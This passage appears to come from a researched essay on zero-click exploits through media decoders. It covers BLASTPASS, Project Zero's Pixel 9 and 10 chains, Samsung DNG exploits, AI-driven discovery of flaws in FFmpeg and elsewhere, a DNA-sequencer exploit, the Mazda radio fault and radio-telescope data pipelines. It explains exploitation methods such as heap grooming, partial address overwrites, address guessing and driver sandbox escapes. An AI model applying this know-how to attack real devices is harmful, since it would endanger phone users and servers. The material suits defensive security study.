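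The flaw let NSO write only one four-byte number, a fixed distance past the end of the buffer, with almost no choice about its value. The decoder then rejected the tables as invalid and stopped reading the picture. Other researchers explained the flaw in detail within weeks, but without a sample of the attack they could not work out how anyone had used it in a single message.

Ian Beer, who wrote Google Project Zero's analysis, obtained samples and at first expected another weird machine. He wrote his own WebP parser to look for one and found that the compressed picture took up only about a kilobyte, nearly all of it the tables needed to cause the overflow. The rest of the 5.5-megabyte file was in a field where camera makers can store whatever they like about a photograph. When Apple's software read this field, it reserved memory nearly half a million times, which left memory arranged as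 NSO wanted.

Because of that arrangement, the misplaced number landed in the memory manager's own records and changed the size of one block from 3 units to 39. The decoder gave up on the picture and released the block. The memory manager then treated all 39 units as free, although other data was still using most of them. When the software loaded the pass's other picture, it put some of the contents in this supposedly free space. They overwrote the last part of an address there, which now led to a counterfeit object that NSO had placed at a round-numbered location. NSO therefore had a good reason to send a pass instead of a single picture, since the phone would still read the second picture after the flaw stopped the decoder from finishing the WebP file.

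Beer found that the file already contained the real addresses the counterfeit object needed. He had crash logs from failed attacks, which recorded how far address randomization had shifted Apple's code on those phones. When he subtracted the shift, the addresses in the object matched suitable places in the code for that model and software build. Before it sent the pass, NSO must therefore have known the phone's model, its build and the current shift for the process it was attacking. Timestamps in the passes suggest that NSO generated a new pass for each attempt.

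How NSO learned the shift is less certain. Citizen Lab and iVerify, a mobile security company, had seen large amounts of traffic for HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, in related attacks. Beer's working theory is that this traffic was a separate exploit that leaked information about the phone's memory. He had no sample of it and calls the HomeKit part mostly a mystery, but the theory fits the evidence well. Jurczyk (2020) had shown that learning addresses remotely is feasible by building an "oracle" that revealed memory addresses on Samsung phones through picture messages.

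Because NSO already had the addresses, it did not need to compute anything inside the decoder. But BLASTPASS relied on a careful arrangement of memory that seemed to work on only a few versions of iOS. When Beer sent the original files to his test phones, the phones only crashed. He reproduced most of the attack only after Matthias Frielingsdorf of iVerify lent him a phone with the same iOS version as the victim's.

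The exploit ran inside BlastDoor, and an encrypted part of it probably contained the means of escape. Beer and Frielingsdorf spent a day looking for the key and concluded that it was not in the file. The exploit took over reading incoming messages and waited for a later message, in a special format, that would supply the key. Nobody has recovered such a message, so the encrypted part remains unknown. Sending the key separately kept anyone who captured the pass from learning how the attack continued, though it did not help NSO take control of the decoder.

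### Project Zero's attack on the Pixel 9

In January 2026, Project Zero published a complete attack on the Pixel 9 that needs no click from the user. It arrives as a message with three audio attachments, which the phone automatically decodes to transcribe them. Project Zero was responding to software makers who had questioned whether flaws in Android's media decoders were exploitable, and whether anyone but the richest attackers could still take over an Android phone without a click.

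The attachments use a Dolby audio format common in films and television. Android phones can't record in this format, so a genuine voice message would almost never use it. The transcription software still passed incoming audio to every decoder on the phone, including Dolby's, as Project Zero (2026) explains in its review of the attack.

The Dolby format sets no limit on the length of one kind of metadata. The decoder adds a little extra space to the stated length and rounds the result up to a multiple of 8. Its programmers checked that the addition could not exceed the largest 64-bit number, but forgot to check the rounding. For a few enormous lengths, rounding up takes the total back to almost zero, and the decoder reserves far too little memory. Another length in the file determines when the copying stops, so an attacker can choose how much memory to overwrite and doesn't face the problem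 of the 32 gigabytes.

The decoder also failed to check whether the metadata was as long as the file said, so an attacker could make it treat nearby memory as part of the recording. Nothing from that memory went back to the sender, but the decoder copied some of it, including addresses the attacker didn't know, to places the attacker chose. A leak that stays inside the phone can be enough if the incoming file can use the leaked data.

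Project Zero also used an old method that doesn't require knowing a full address. The processor stores the last digits of an address first, so a short overflow can replace those digits without changing the rest. If a decoder stores the address 83,521,340 and the attacker knows only that it ends in 340, changing the ending to 780 gives an address 440 bytes further on, whatever the earlier digits are.

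On the Pixel, address randomization also affected two hexadecimal digits that Project Zero had to replace, one for the decoder's working memory and one for its code. Each digit had 16 about equally likely values, and the exploit guessed them, so the chance of getting both right was 1 in 256. Natalie Silvanovich, who leads Project Zero and wrote the exploit, had expected these low digits to be less trouble. She concluded that randomizing them slowed her work much more than randomizing the high ones.

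A wrong guess crashes the decoder, but Android restarts it after about three seconds and the attacker can send the message again. The published exploit always uses the same guess and depends on the addresses changing between attempts. If they change at every restart, success takes 256 attempts on average, or nearly 13 minutes, and the chance of success within an hour is about 99 percent. Project Zero estimates an average of about six minutes, which would be right if each failure ruled out one of the 256 combinations, so that an attacker needed to try half of them on average. Other activity on the phone also occasionally makes an attempt fail.

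*A 0-Click Exploit Chain For The Pixel 10*, by Silvanovich and Jenkins, describes exploiting the flaw "without device feedback". The attacker doesn't need to learn why an attempt failed, but the phone has to keep restarting the decoder, and the attacker has to be able to keep sending messages.

The two guesses only gave Project Zero a foothold in the decoder's code. The exploit still needed a function for writing to files, which the decoder's library did not normally use. It took the address of a different function and repeatedly ran a fragment of existing code that added a fixed number to it, until it reached the address of the function it needed. As with NSO's adder, this works because randomization does not change the distance between the two functions. But the attacker has to know that distance, which depends on the version of the phone's system library.

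### From the decoder to the whole phone

The decoder ran in a sandbox, so Project Zero needed a second flaw. Seth Jenkins describes finding it in a video chip's driver, the software that controls the chip (Project Zero, 2026). The sandbox allowed access to this driver because video decoders need the chip. Jenkins found three bugs in the driver in a couple of hours, and one gave control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. To show what this made possible, he had the phone take a photograph and send it over the internet.

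Two of the Pixel 9's defenses were weaker than they should have been. Android's standard code includes a filter that blocks a decoder from making operating system requests it has no reason to make. Samsung's Galaxy S24 enforced such a filter, but the Pixel 9 lacked one. The Pixel's kernel was also effectively at a known address, because of a problem developers had known about since 2016. Project Zero estimates that the filter would have added at least a month of one person's work to developing its exploit, and that working randomization of the kernel's address would have added about six weeks.

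The project took less effort than the researchers expected. They spent about three weeks preparing to study the Dolby decoder, then found the flaw in less than two days. Exploiting it took eight person-weeks, and a basic exploit for the driver took another three. But the team was exceptionally skilled and had expert colleagues to consult, and Silvanovich calls the flaw "an exceptionally high quality bug". Most flaws would presumably take longer to exploit or prove useless.

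Dolby played down the danger in its notice, stating that the most common result was for the media player to crash or restart. Project Zero objected that this is true of even the most severe memory corruption flaws. Samsung was the first phone maker to fix the flaw, 139 days after Project Zero reported it. Google fixed it on the Pixel 54 days later.

The same Dolby decoder is on iPhones and Macs, but Project Zero could not exploit the flaw there. Apple had compiled the decoder with an option that adds a check on every write to a buffer, which stops the overflow. An attacker who knew everything about Dolby's format and source code, but not how Apple had compiled the code, would have prepared an exploit that failed.

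### Adapting the attack to the Pixel 10

Project Zero then tried to repeat the attack on Google's next phone, the Pixel 10. According to Project Zero (2026), changing the audio exploit was fairly straightforward and mostly involved replacing distances between pieces of code in the Pixel 9's library with those in the Pixel 10's. The original exploit had put its own instructions in a small function that reports a damaged stack, but the Pixel 10 protects return addresses in a different way that doesn't require this function. After some trial and error, Project Zero chose a function that runs only once, when the decoder starts.

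The escape from the sandbox had to be entirely new because the Pixel 10 has a different video chip, with a driver by the same developers. Jenkins and a colleague, Jann Horn, found a flaw in the driver after two hours. It was supposed to give programs access to a small area of memory belonging to the chip, but it never checked how much they asked for. A program could request a larger area that included the kernel, which was always at the same distance from the chip's memory. Five lines of code were enough to read and change the kernel, and the full exploit took less than a day to write.

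An attacker who had a Pixel 10 could therefore switch to that target easily, because the phone had the same flaw in the same decoder from the same supplier, and the general method carried over. But someone still had to look up the details of the new phone's software to turn the method into a working file.

### Newer attacks through images and documents

Attackers have continued to exploit bugs in decoders. Between July 2024 and February 2025, people uploaded six suspicious pictures to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious software. Project Zero (2025) found they were exploits for Samsung phones, and their filenames suggest they had arrived through WhatsApp. A Samsung service that provides AI features regularly scans the pictures on the phone, and this scan triggered the attack. WhatsApp isn't supposed to download pictures from strangers automatically, so the victim may have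 had to tap the picture first, in which case this was not a zero-click attack.

The pictures were in DNG, a format for unprocessed photographs. A DNG file can contain instructions for correcting the image, for example to remove lens distortion. One instruction adds a number to a chosen color layer. The pictures had three layers, numbered 0 to 2, but the attackers' instructions referred to layers numbered in the thousands. Samsung's decoder did not check that these layers existed, so it wrote to the places in memory where they would have been.

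These attackers also had to find addresses without receiving any data back from the phone. They used an instruction that replaces each 16-bit value in the image with another value from a table. Photographers can use it to adjust brightness, but the attackers applied it to 16 bits of a memory address and filled in the correct replacement for every value they expected. Samsung's decoder had seven versions, and randomization gave those bits 16 possible values for each version, so the attackers had to fill in at most 112 of the table's 65,536 entries. Further replacements let the file copy addresses out of the decoder's memory and convert them into the ones the attackers needed.

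The table made the picture less dependent on one version of the software, but only for versions the attackers had already studied. They also made separate pictures for two of Android's memory managers. Two pictures, one for each memory manager, seem to have arrived on the same day, possibly on the same phone. The attackers may have sent both because they did not know which memory manager the phone used.

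A more recent case involves fonts. On September 28, 2026, Apple fixed a flaw in its software for drawing images and PDFs, and warned that attackers might have used it against specific people. *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Meta's security team had discovered the flaw. *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (Swati Khandelwal, The Hacker News, 2026) describes what the security firm Calif found when it compared the software before and after the fix. Two parts of the drawing code handled very large coordinates differently. One reduced them to the largest permitted value and the other cut off their leading digits, so the software reserved too little memory for a character and drew past the edge of that memory.

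Calif made a PDF that crashes iPhones and Macs that lack the fix, but it did not turn the crash into an exploit, and it had no copy of the real attack. WhatsApp had recently begun to check PDFs for suspicious fonts, which is circumstantial evidence that the attack may have come through WhatsApp. It is not known whether the victims had to do anything for it to work. Phone makers are still finding flaws that could be used without a click. In December 2026 Google fixed one in an Android video decoder, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026).

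### Knowledge, feedback and attempts

FORCEDENTRY and the Samsung pictures are the closest of these attacks to a one-way signal. In both, the file found the addresses it needed, and the phone did not have to send anything back before the attackers took control of the decoder. The attackers could design such files because they had already studied the decoders. The Pixel exploits replaced part of that work with guessing, which was practical only because there were 256 possibilities and the phone allowed unlimited attempts.

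| Attack | What the attackers had to know | Feedback from the phone | Attempts | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORCEDENTRY | The decoder's code and how it arranged memory, but not the current addresses | None needed to take control; the phone later reported its model and software build | Designed to work with one file; success rate unknown | Ran outside BlastDoor in a weaker sandbox, then escaped |
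| BLASTPASS | The model, software build and current addresses | Needed in advance, probably through a separate leak | Designed to work with one pass, though some attempts failed | Ran inside BlastDoor; the encrypted part probably contained an escape |
| Pixel 9 | The exact versions of the decoder and system library | None, but the decoder had to restart after each crash | 1 in 256 succeeds | Escaped through a flaw in a video driver |
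| Pixel 10 | The same details for the new phone's software | None, as on the Pixel 9 | Probably similar to the Pixel 9 | Escaped through a flaw in a different video driver |
| Samsung pictures | Seven versions of the decoder, and the type of memory manager | None needed to take control | Designed to work with one picture for each memory manager | Ran in the Samsung service that scans pictures |

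## How common exploitable decoders are

These attacks show that popular phones had decoders with usable flaws. They don't show how common such flaws are, because attackers don't publish their failed searches and researchers seldom do. Counts of reported vulnerabilities are a poor guide too, since headlines often merge four different quantities:

| Quantity | What makes it rise or fall |
|---|---|
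| Flaws present in the software | Programmers add flaws when they write or change code, and remove them when they fix it |
| Flaws that someone has found | More searching raises the number, even if the software stays the same |
| Flaws that an attacker could exploit | The number depends on the attacker's skill and knowledge, and on the target's defenses |
| Flaws that attackers have exploited | Attackers choose the flaws that suit them, and victims notice only some attacks |

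### Fuzzing

The standard way to look for flaws in a decoder is fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer typically takes a valid file, changes a few bytes at random, runs the decoder on the result and repeats. Engineers usually compile the decoder with checks that stop it as soon as it reads or writes outside a buffer, because a small overflow might otherwise go unnoticed.

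Random changes alone rarely find bugs that depend on several exact bytes. If a decoder fails only when four particular bytes all have the right values, a random guess gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Many fuzzers therefore record which parts of the program run on each file, and keep any file that makes a new part run as a starting point for further changes. If each correct byte leads the decoder into new code, the fuzzer can find the bytes one at a time, in about 256 guesses each, or about 1,000 in total.

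Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software, since 2016. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, an average of about 13 vulnerabilities per project, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. The service tests programs continuously, and Google (2017) reported that it often caught a new flaw within hours of the change that introduced it.

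Even so, OSS-Fuzz missed the WebP flaw that NSO used in BLASTPASS, which was in Google's own decoder library, libwebp. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* points out that none of Google's extensive fuzzing had flagged it. In Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, Ben Hawkes, a former head of Project Zero, worked out that a file triggers the flaw only if it has several valid tables of the largest possible size, followed by a particular kind of invalid one. Building a large table mostly runs the same code as building a small one, so a fuzzer does not prioritize a file that is halfway to the overflow over any other file.

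The 16-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg went undetected for a similar reason. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). But the line causes harm only when a frame has more than 65,000 slices, and frames in ordinary videos have only a handful.

Fuzzers also miss flaws in code they never reach. An engineer has to write a small program, called a fuzz target, that passes the altered inputs to the functions under test. In 2024 Google used language models to write more fuzz targets, which extended testing to over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. The new targets exposed a roughly 20-year-old flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Google told The Hacker News (2024) that the existing human-written targets could not have found it. A later project found a 25-year-old OpenSSL flaw after repairing broken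 fuzz targets, although FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* rates it low in severity.

### Old flaws that AI systems found

A language model can look for flaws by reading the code, forming a guess and then running the program to test it. Someone who reads FFmpeg's code can notice that a table holds 16-bit numbers while the counter has 32 bits, without producing a video that triggers the flaw by chance. Carlini and colleagues traced the mistake to 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added the decoder for H.264, a very common video format. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when they reorganized the code. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing about $10,000, also found flaws in the decoders for two newer video formats.

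That search missed many vulnerabilities. The security company depthfirst later ran its own AI system on FFmpeg and found 21 more that were previously unknown, several of them 15 to 20 years old. The work cost about $1,000, according to depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*. The company also showed that an attacker could use at least one of the flaws as a step toward running code on the target.

Some of the FFmpeg flaws are more serious than the 16-year-old one. Anthropic's flaw report *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes an 83-byte file that makes the decoder for Dirac, a little-used video format, write about 18,000 bytes past the end of a buffer. Mythos Preview rated this flaw critical, and an outside security firm rated it high. The decoder writes only zeros there, so an attacker would have less control than with the toy decoder's overflow.

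Decoders for little-used formats matter because most programs that rely on FFmpeg include them. In 2026 JFrog, a software security company, described a critical flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a format for professional video editing. Every standard build of FFmpeg contains this decoder, so an attacker can reach it through almost any program that uses FFmpeg to open videos.

Decoder flaws also expose servers that process uploads. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* describes flaws in HEIF and AVIF image decoders that could have let an attacker run code at Slack and Meta, and on GitHub's product for companies. An attacker could upload test images to work out roughly which decoder version a site used, then send a matching exploit.

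It is less clear how much better the newest AI systems are at finding flaws. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, and found the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. No comparable benchmark existed for finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations were 262 percent above their 2025 level in May 2026, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organizations were also searching much harder. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

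### Reports, fixes and attacks

Security organizations give each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in a shared catalog. VulnCheck, a company that tracks CVEs, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. According to The Next Web, Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 flaws, and the company attributed the surge to AI discovery.

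These figures count only the flaws that have been found. Part of their growth comes from more organizations being able to issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker. Many of the records also concern websites or business software and have nothing to do with decoding media.

Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes it. Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May totals below are preserved in a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026), and the November totals come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

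| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number still without one roughly tripled. These reports came from a much larger pool of 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent as real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious.

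VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, is more critical and counts only 217 fixes, the number marked as fixed in a ledger of individual findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) describes this ledger as separate from the dashboard. Neither figure covers all of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that flaws companies like Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products never appear in the ledger.

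Garrity's better evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. The confirmed share is far below 94 percent, partly because the service leaves the checking to maintainers and partly because the outside firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainers don't consider it a security problem. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges that finding more vulnerabilities adds work for the people who fix them, and describes Google's effort to generate the fixes automatically.

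VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of published vulnerabilities, a share that has remained steady. Among flaws attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, the share was 1.3 percent (14 of 1,061), according to VulnCheck figures reported by The Next Web.

If the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stays steady while the total grows, the number exploited grows too. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's threat intelligence team counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. The team attributes the rise mainly to attackers turning published flaws into exploits more quickly, rather than to a surge in flaws that nobody else knew about. Counts vary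 widely by source, and VulnCheck logged 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first six months of 2026.

The 1.4 percent probably understates the chance that a flaw is exploitable, because an attacker who has found one way in may ignore a hundred other usable flaws, and because attacks like BLASTPASS target few people and can go unnoticed for a long time. Cheng and colleagues tested exploit-writing models on 898 known vulnerabilities, and the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that an attacker could probably use 60 to 70 percent of them to run code with standard defenses off. That share is too high for flaws in general, because the benchmark included only flaws that someone had already learned to trigger, and real targets usually have their defenses on.

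### The odds for a single decoder

Nobody has measured how often a complex decoder contains a usable flaw, but some evidence sets a lower limit. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview with single runs on entry points from roughly 1,000 projects. The model took full control of ten targets, all with the latest fixes, so it succeeded against at most about one project in 100. The true share must be higher, because a single run is a shallow search, and runs on FFmpeg were still finding new flaws after hundreds of attempts.

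Known attacks suggest much higher odds that a decoder is exploitable, but they are a biased sample because they include only decoders that someone has broken. Project Zero's work on the Dolby decoder is better evidence, because the team chose its target before it knew of any flaw and then found one it could exploit. But this is only one case, and the team had picked a decoder that looked promising to attack.

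The chance that a program has at least one exploitable decoder rises quickly with the number of decoders it offers. If each of *n* decoders independently has a probability *p* of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The attackers behind FORCEDENTRY could choose from more than 20 decoders in Apple's image library. With 20 decoders, a 1 percent chance for each gives 18 percent overall, 5 percent gives 64 percent and 10 percent gives 88 percent. Flaws in real decoders are not independent, since the same programmers often write several decoders and repeat their mistakes, but adding decoders still raises the overall chance.

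A library as large as FFmpeg probably contains at least one usable flaw at any time. For a single decoder that has had years of fuzzing and expert review, the chance of such a flaw could be anywhere from a few percent to more than 50%, given the evidence. These estimates are for an attacker who can study the decoder and test an exploit on it.

### Whether the flaws are running out

If people fix flaws faster than programmers add them, decoders will gradually become safer. In a given year, the number of flaws present changes by

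new flaws added − flaws removed.

Discovering a flaw doesn't change this sum. Anthropic has reported 4,458 flaws that are still unfixed, and even after a fix is released, a phone keeps the flaw until its owner installs the fix.

Curl offers some evidence that a program's flaws can run low. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined it, and Epoch AI reports that the model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. FFmpeg's flaws, however, seem not to have run low. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *Twenty One Zero-Days in FFmpeg* recalled that people had been fuzzing it for years and finding "a nearly inexhaustible supply of memory corruption bugs".

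The age of FFmpeg's flaws shows that earlier searches missed them, but not that new flaws are replacing the ones people fix. The 2010 change is better evidence of replacement, because it turned a harmless mistake into a vulnerability without adding a feature. OSS-Fuzz often catches new flaws within hours, which also shows that programmers keep introducing them, although those flaws may never reach users.

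Data on when each flaw entered the code could settle the question, and a project's version history usually shows this. If people search just as hard but find fewer old flaws, the old stock is running out. If they also keep finding recent flaws at the same rate, new code is replacing the old flaws with new ones. Search effort has to stay constant, because otherwise a larger budget alone could explain a rise in discoveries.

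Researchers could also estimate how many flaws a program has by comparing independent searches of it, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's flaws. If it was equally likely to find any flaw, it found about 40 percent of all the flaws, so the total is about 200. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, and similar AI models probably notice the same ones. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

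The more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are weak evidence of how often separate searches find the same flaws. Garrity takes them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but many were duplicates of Anthropic's own findings, according to the company's *About this dashboard* (2026).

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, because they will be able to use AI models to fix bugs before releasing new code. If they are right, equally thorough searches should find fewer newly introduced flaws in each successive version of a decoder.

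## From physical signal to software: DNA sequencers, car radios and radio telescopes

The decoders in these attacks received files exactly as someone had written them. A message from another civilization would instead arrive as a physical wave, which an instrument would have to measure before software could read it. Measurement adds errors, and the people who run the instrument decide how to arrange the results in a file. An exploit would have to survive both the errors and the formatting. The best experiment on whether an exploit can get through this process used DNA.

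### An exploit written in DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, written as A, C, G and T. A sequencing machine reads short stretches of the chain and writes each one, called a read, as a line of letters in a text file. Other programs then compress the file, assemble the reads or look for mutations. In *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing* (2017), Ney, Koscher and colleagues reported making a strand of DNA that gave them control of the computer analyzing it.

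The University of Washington team targeted fqzcomp, a program that compresses sequencing files, and rewrote part of it to include a buffer too small for the reads. The altered program packed each base into two bits, so four bases made a byte. The team also switched off address randomization and stack cookies, and let the processor execute instructions stored on the stack.

The first exploit was 94 bytes long, or 376 DNA bases, and the synthesis company could not make the strand. Repeated bytes became repeated stretches of DNA, which can fold back on themselves. One jump instruction became 13 Ts in a row, but the company's limit was nine. Part of the strand also had too few Cs and Gs, which bind more tightly than As and Ts and keep the molecule stable.

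The second exploit was 43 bytes long. Like Solar Designer's attack of 1997, it used a library function already in memory, and it gave that function a text command to connect to the team's server. It contained no processor instructions, so it did not need an executable stack. Using text also solved most of the chemical problem, because every lowercase letter begins with the bits 01, which the program used for C. The strand should have been 172 bases long, but a bug in the team's software repeated the last byte and made it 176. A strand of that length cost $89.

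The sequencer produced 811,118 reads, and 76.2 percent of them had no errors. It read each strand forward or backward at random, and the exploit worked only when read forward. Of the error-free reads, 49.1 percent ran forward, so 37.4 percent of all reads were working exploits. The altered program overflowed on the first read in a file, so the attack succeeded only if that read was a working exploit. The sequencer wrote four files, which gave an 84.5 percent chance that at least one would succeed. In the experiment, only the first file did, and it gave the team control of the computer.

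Noise limits how long such an exploit can be. If errors affect each base independently, a success rate of 76.2 percent over 176 bases implies about one error in 650 bases. A 1,000-byte exploit would need 4,000 bases and would arrive intact only about once in 500 attempts, even if the machine could read the whole strand at once. Ney and colleagues suggest protecting the payload with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant data that a program can use to repair errors. But there is no reason to expect the target to have that program, so the attacker would first have to gain control with a part of the exploit that arrived without errors.

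The experiment proves that a physical sample can carry a working exploit through a measuring instrument. It does not show that such an exploit would work against an unaltered program with its normal protections, and the University of Washington team's public summary, *Computer Security and Privacy in DNA Sequencing*, says that readers have no reason for alarm. The laboratory had set the machine to read 177 bases from every strand, and the altered program's buffer was too small for any read of that length, so harmless DNA would have overflowed it too. The attackers' DNA determined what data the overflow wrote.

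Ney and colleagues unexpectedly found 37 copies of their exploit, 30 of them without errors, in another research group's file. Laboratories often sequence several customers' samples together, then sort the reads by a short label attached to each strand. This sorting is imperfect.

### Flaws in unaltered DNA software

The team also examined 13 programs that biologists use, all written in C or C++. It counted calls to functions that can easily overflow a buffer, such as one that copies text without checking the available space. The biology programs averaged 2.0 such calls per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.19 in ten programs that attackers had long targeted, such as web servers. Both groups had about the same number of fixed-size buffers. These counts are only a rough sign of risk, since a programmer can use a dangerous function safely.

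The team searched more closely, found buffer overflows in three of the 13 programs, and made files that crashed them. One program had room for 2,000 bases per read but by mistake accepted reads of almost 25,000. Beside the smaller limit, a programmer had written "that's pretty arbitrary... should be enough for now". Another program overflowed on reads longer than 5,000 bases. The third, samtools, failed on a malformed header, the part at the start of a file that describes the rest. The team did not try to turn any of these crashes into a working exploit.

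An attacker who supplied only a tube of DNA would have had trouble exploiting these flaws. The team's sequencer could read at most about 300 bases at a time, too few to trigger the flaws in the first two programs. A long strand might trigger them on machines that can read more than 60,000 bases. The samtools flaw depends on the file's header, which normally comes from the laboratory's own software, while the DNA supplies only the sequence of letters. Someone who could upload a file directly could exploit all three flaws, and Ney and colleagues point out that a large public archive of sequencing data accepts files from anyone who creates an account.

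### The car radios that could not leave one station

In early 2022 a radio broadcast disabled computers in cars around Seattle, apparently by accident. The dashboard systems in 2014 to 2017 Mazdas kept restarting, and the radios would play only KUOW, a public station at 94.9 FM. Many drivers also lost navigation, Bluetooth and the backup camera. KUOW's *A mystery we couldn't resist* reported that service managers at three dealerships had received a large number of calls, and one driver said a dealer had told him he was one of hundreds.

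KUOW broadcasts in HD Radio, a digital format that can carry song titles and pictures as well as sound. Mazda told GeekWire that between January 24 and 31 a Seattle station had "sent image files with no extension" (an ending such as .jpeg), which caused the problem in cars with older software. According to RBR, Dan Tappan, a computer scientist at Eastern Washington University, thought the car's computer might have tried to open a file whose format it could not identify. Apple's software had the opposite weakness in 2021, when it ignored the extension.

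The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. KUOW's operations director told GeekWire that the only picture the station supplied was its logo. *Mazda Owners Say NPR Radio Signal Is Bricking Their Infotainment Systems* (Stumpf, 2022) reported that the station had received no agreed explanation, and noted that nobody could establish the exact cause without examining Mazda's code. Some dealers blamed the new 5G phone network, but this is very unlikely because 5G uses different frequencies and would not have affected only cars tuned to one station.

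The cars' systems were still restarting in the second week of February, after the broadcasts that Mazda blamed had ended, so the faulty file had presumably changed some of their stored data. Mazda offered to replace a control unit, which one dealer priced at $1,500, free of charge.

Stumpf also describes an earlier fault in Mazda's software that made the system restart on certain audio files. In 2019 the podcast *Reply All* traced it to the characters "%I" in the title or artist's name. In the C function for formatting text, a percent sign marks the start of an instruction, so a program that uses a title as the text to be formatted can treat part of the title as an instruction.

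Neither fault is known to have given anyone control of a car's computer, and nobody seems to have intended any harm. But if Mazda is right, the Seattle case shows that an ordinary broadcast can disable a receiver that nobody has attacked or studied. This was possible because the radio contained a decoder for the station's format. The station sent complete files, with names and internal structure, and the car opened them automatically.

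### From the antenna to a file

A radio telescope has no decoder for an alien broadcast, and it stores its measurements in a format its own engineers chose. Breakthrough Listen, the largest SETI program so far, has published an unusually full account of this process. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (Lebofsky, Croft and colleagues, 2019) describes what happens to the data from two large telescopes, at Green Bank in West Virginia and Parkes in Australia.

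The antenna turns the wave into a varying voltage, and filters remove some frequencies with strong human interference. A digitizer measures the voltage at fixed intervals. For each frequency channel, about 3 million hertz wide, it produces four 8-bit numbers at each time step, two for each polarization (the direction in which the wave vibrates). The observatory's network carries these numbers to a cluster of computers, which writes them to disk in blocks. Each block starts with a header in the style of FITS, a standard astronomical format, that lists details such as the telescope, the target and the block's length.

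Between observing sessions, the computers apply a Fourier transform, which calculates from a series of samples how strong the signal is at each frequency. They square the results, add the two polarizations and sum the power over a chosen interval. The result is a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing power by frequency and time. The software writes it as a filterbank file, which is a header followed by the grid, and later converts it to HDF5, a format common in many sciences. Breakthrough Listen's optical telescope stores its images as FITS files.

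Search programs then look for narrow tones that drift slowly in frequency, as a signal from a transmitter on a rotating planet would, and list each one as a "hit". Analysts examine plots of the best candidates. Machine learning now does more of this work (Croft 2026, *The Robots are Coming*). Some systems learn to recognize known kinds of signals or interference, while others look for anything unusual. One search divided its data into about 100 billion pieces, each 220 hertz wide, and used statistical scores to choose about 20,000 for people to examine.

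The sender's influence at each step is limited:

| Step | What the sender can influence | What the observatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna and receiver | The strength and timing of the wave | Where to point, and which frequencies to admit |
| Digitizer | The sample values | How many samples to take, and the size of each |
| Raw file | The sample values | The length of each block, the header and the file name |
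| Fourier transform | The resulting values | The number of samples and frequencies in each calculation |
| Averaging | The totals, but not the details within an interval | The length of the interval |
| Filterbank, HDF5 and FITS files | The values in the grid, and through them the size of any compressed data | The dimensions of the grid and everything in the header |
| Search software | The number, strength and frequencies of the hits | The threshold for a hit and the limits on what to save |
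| Plots | The brightness of the points | The size and format of the picture |
| Machine-learning classifier | The values it receives, and so its score | The size of the input and what happens after each score |

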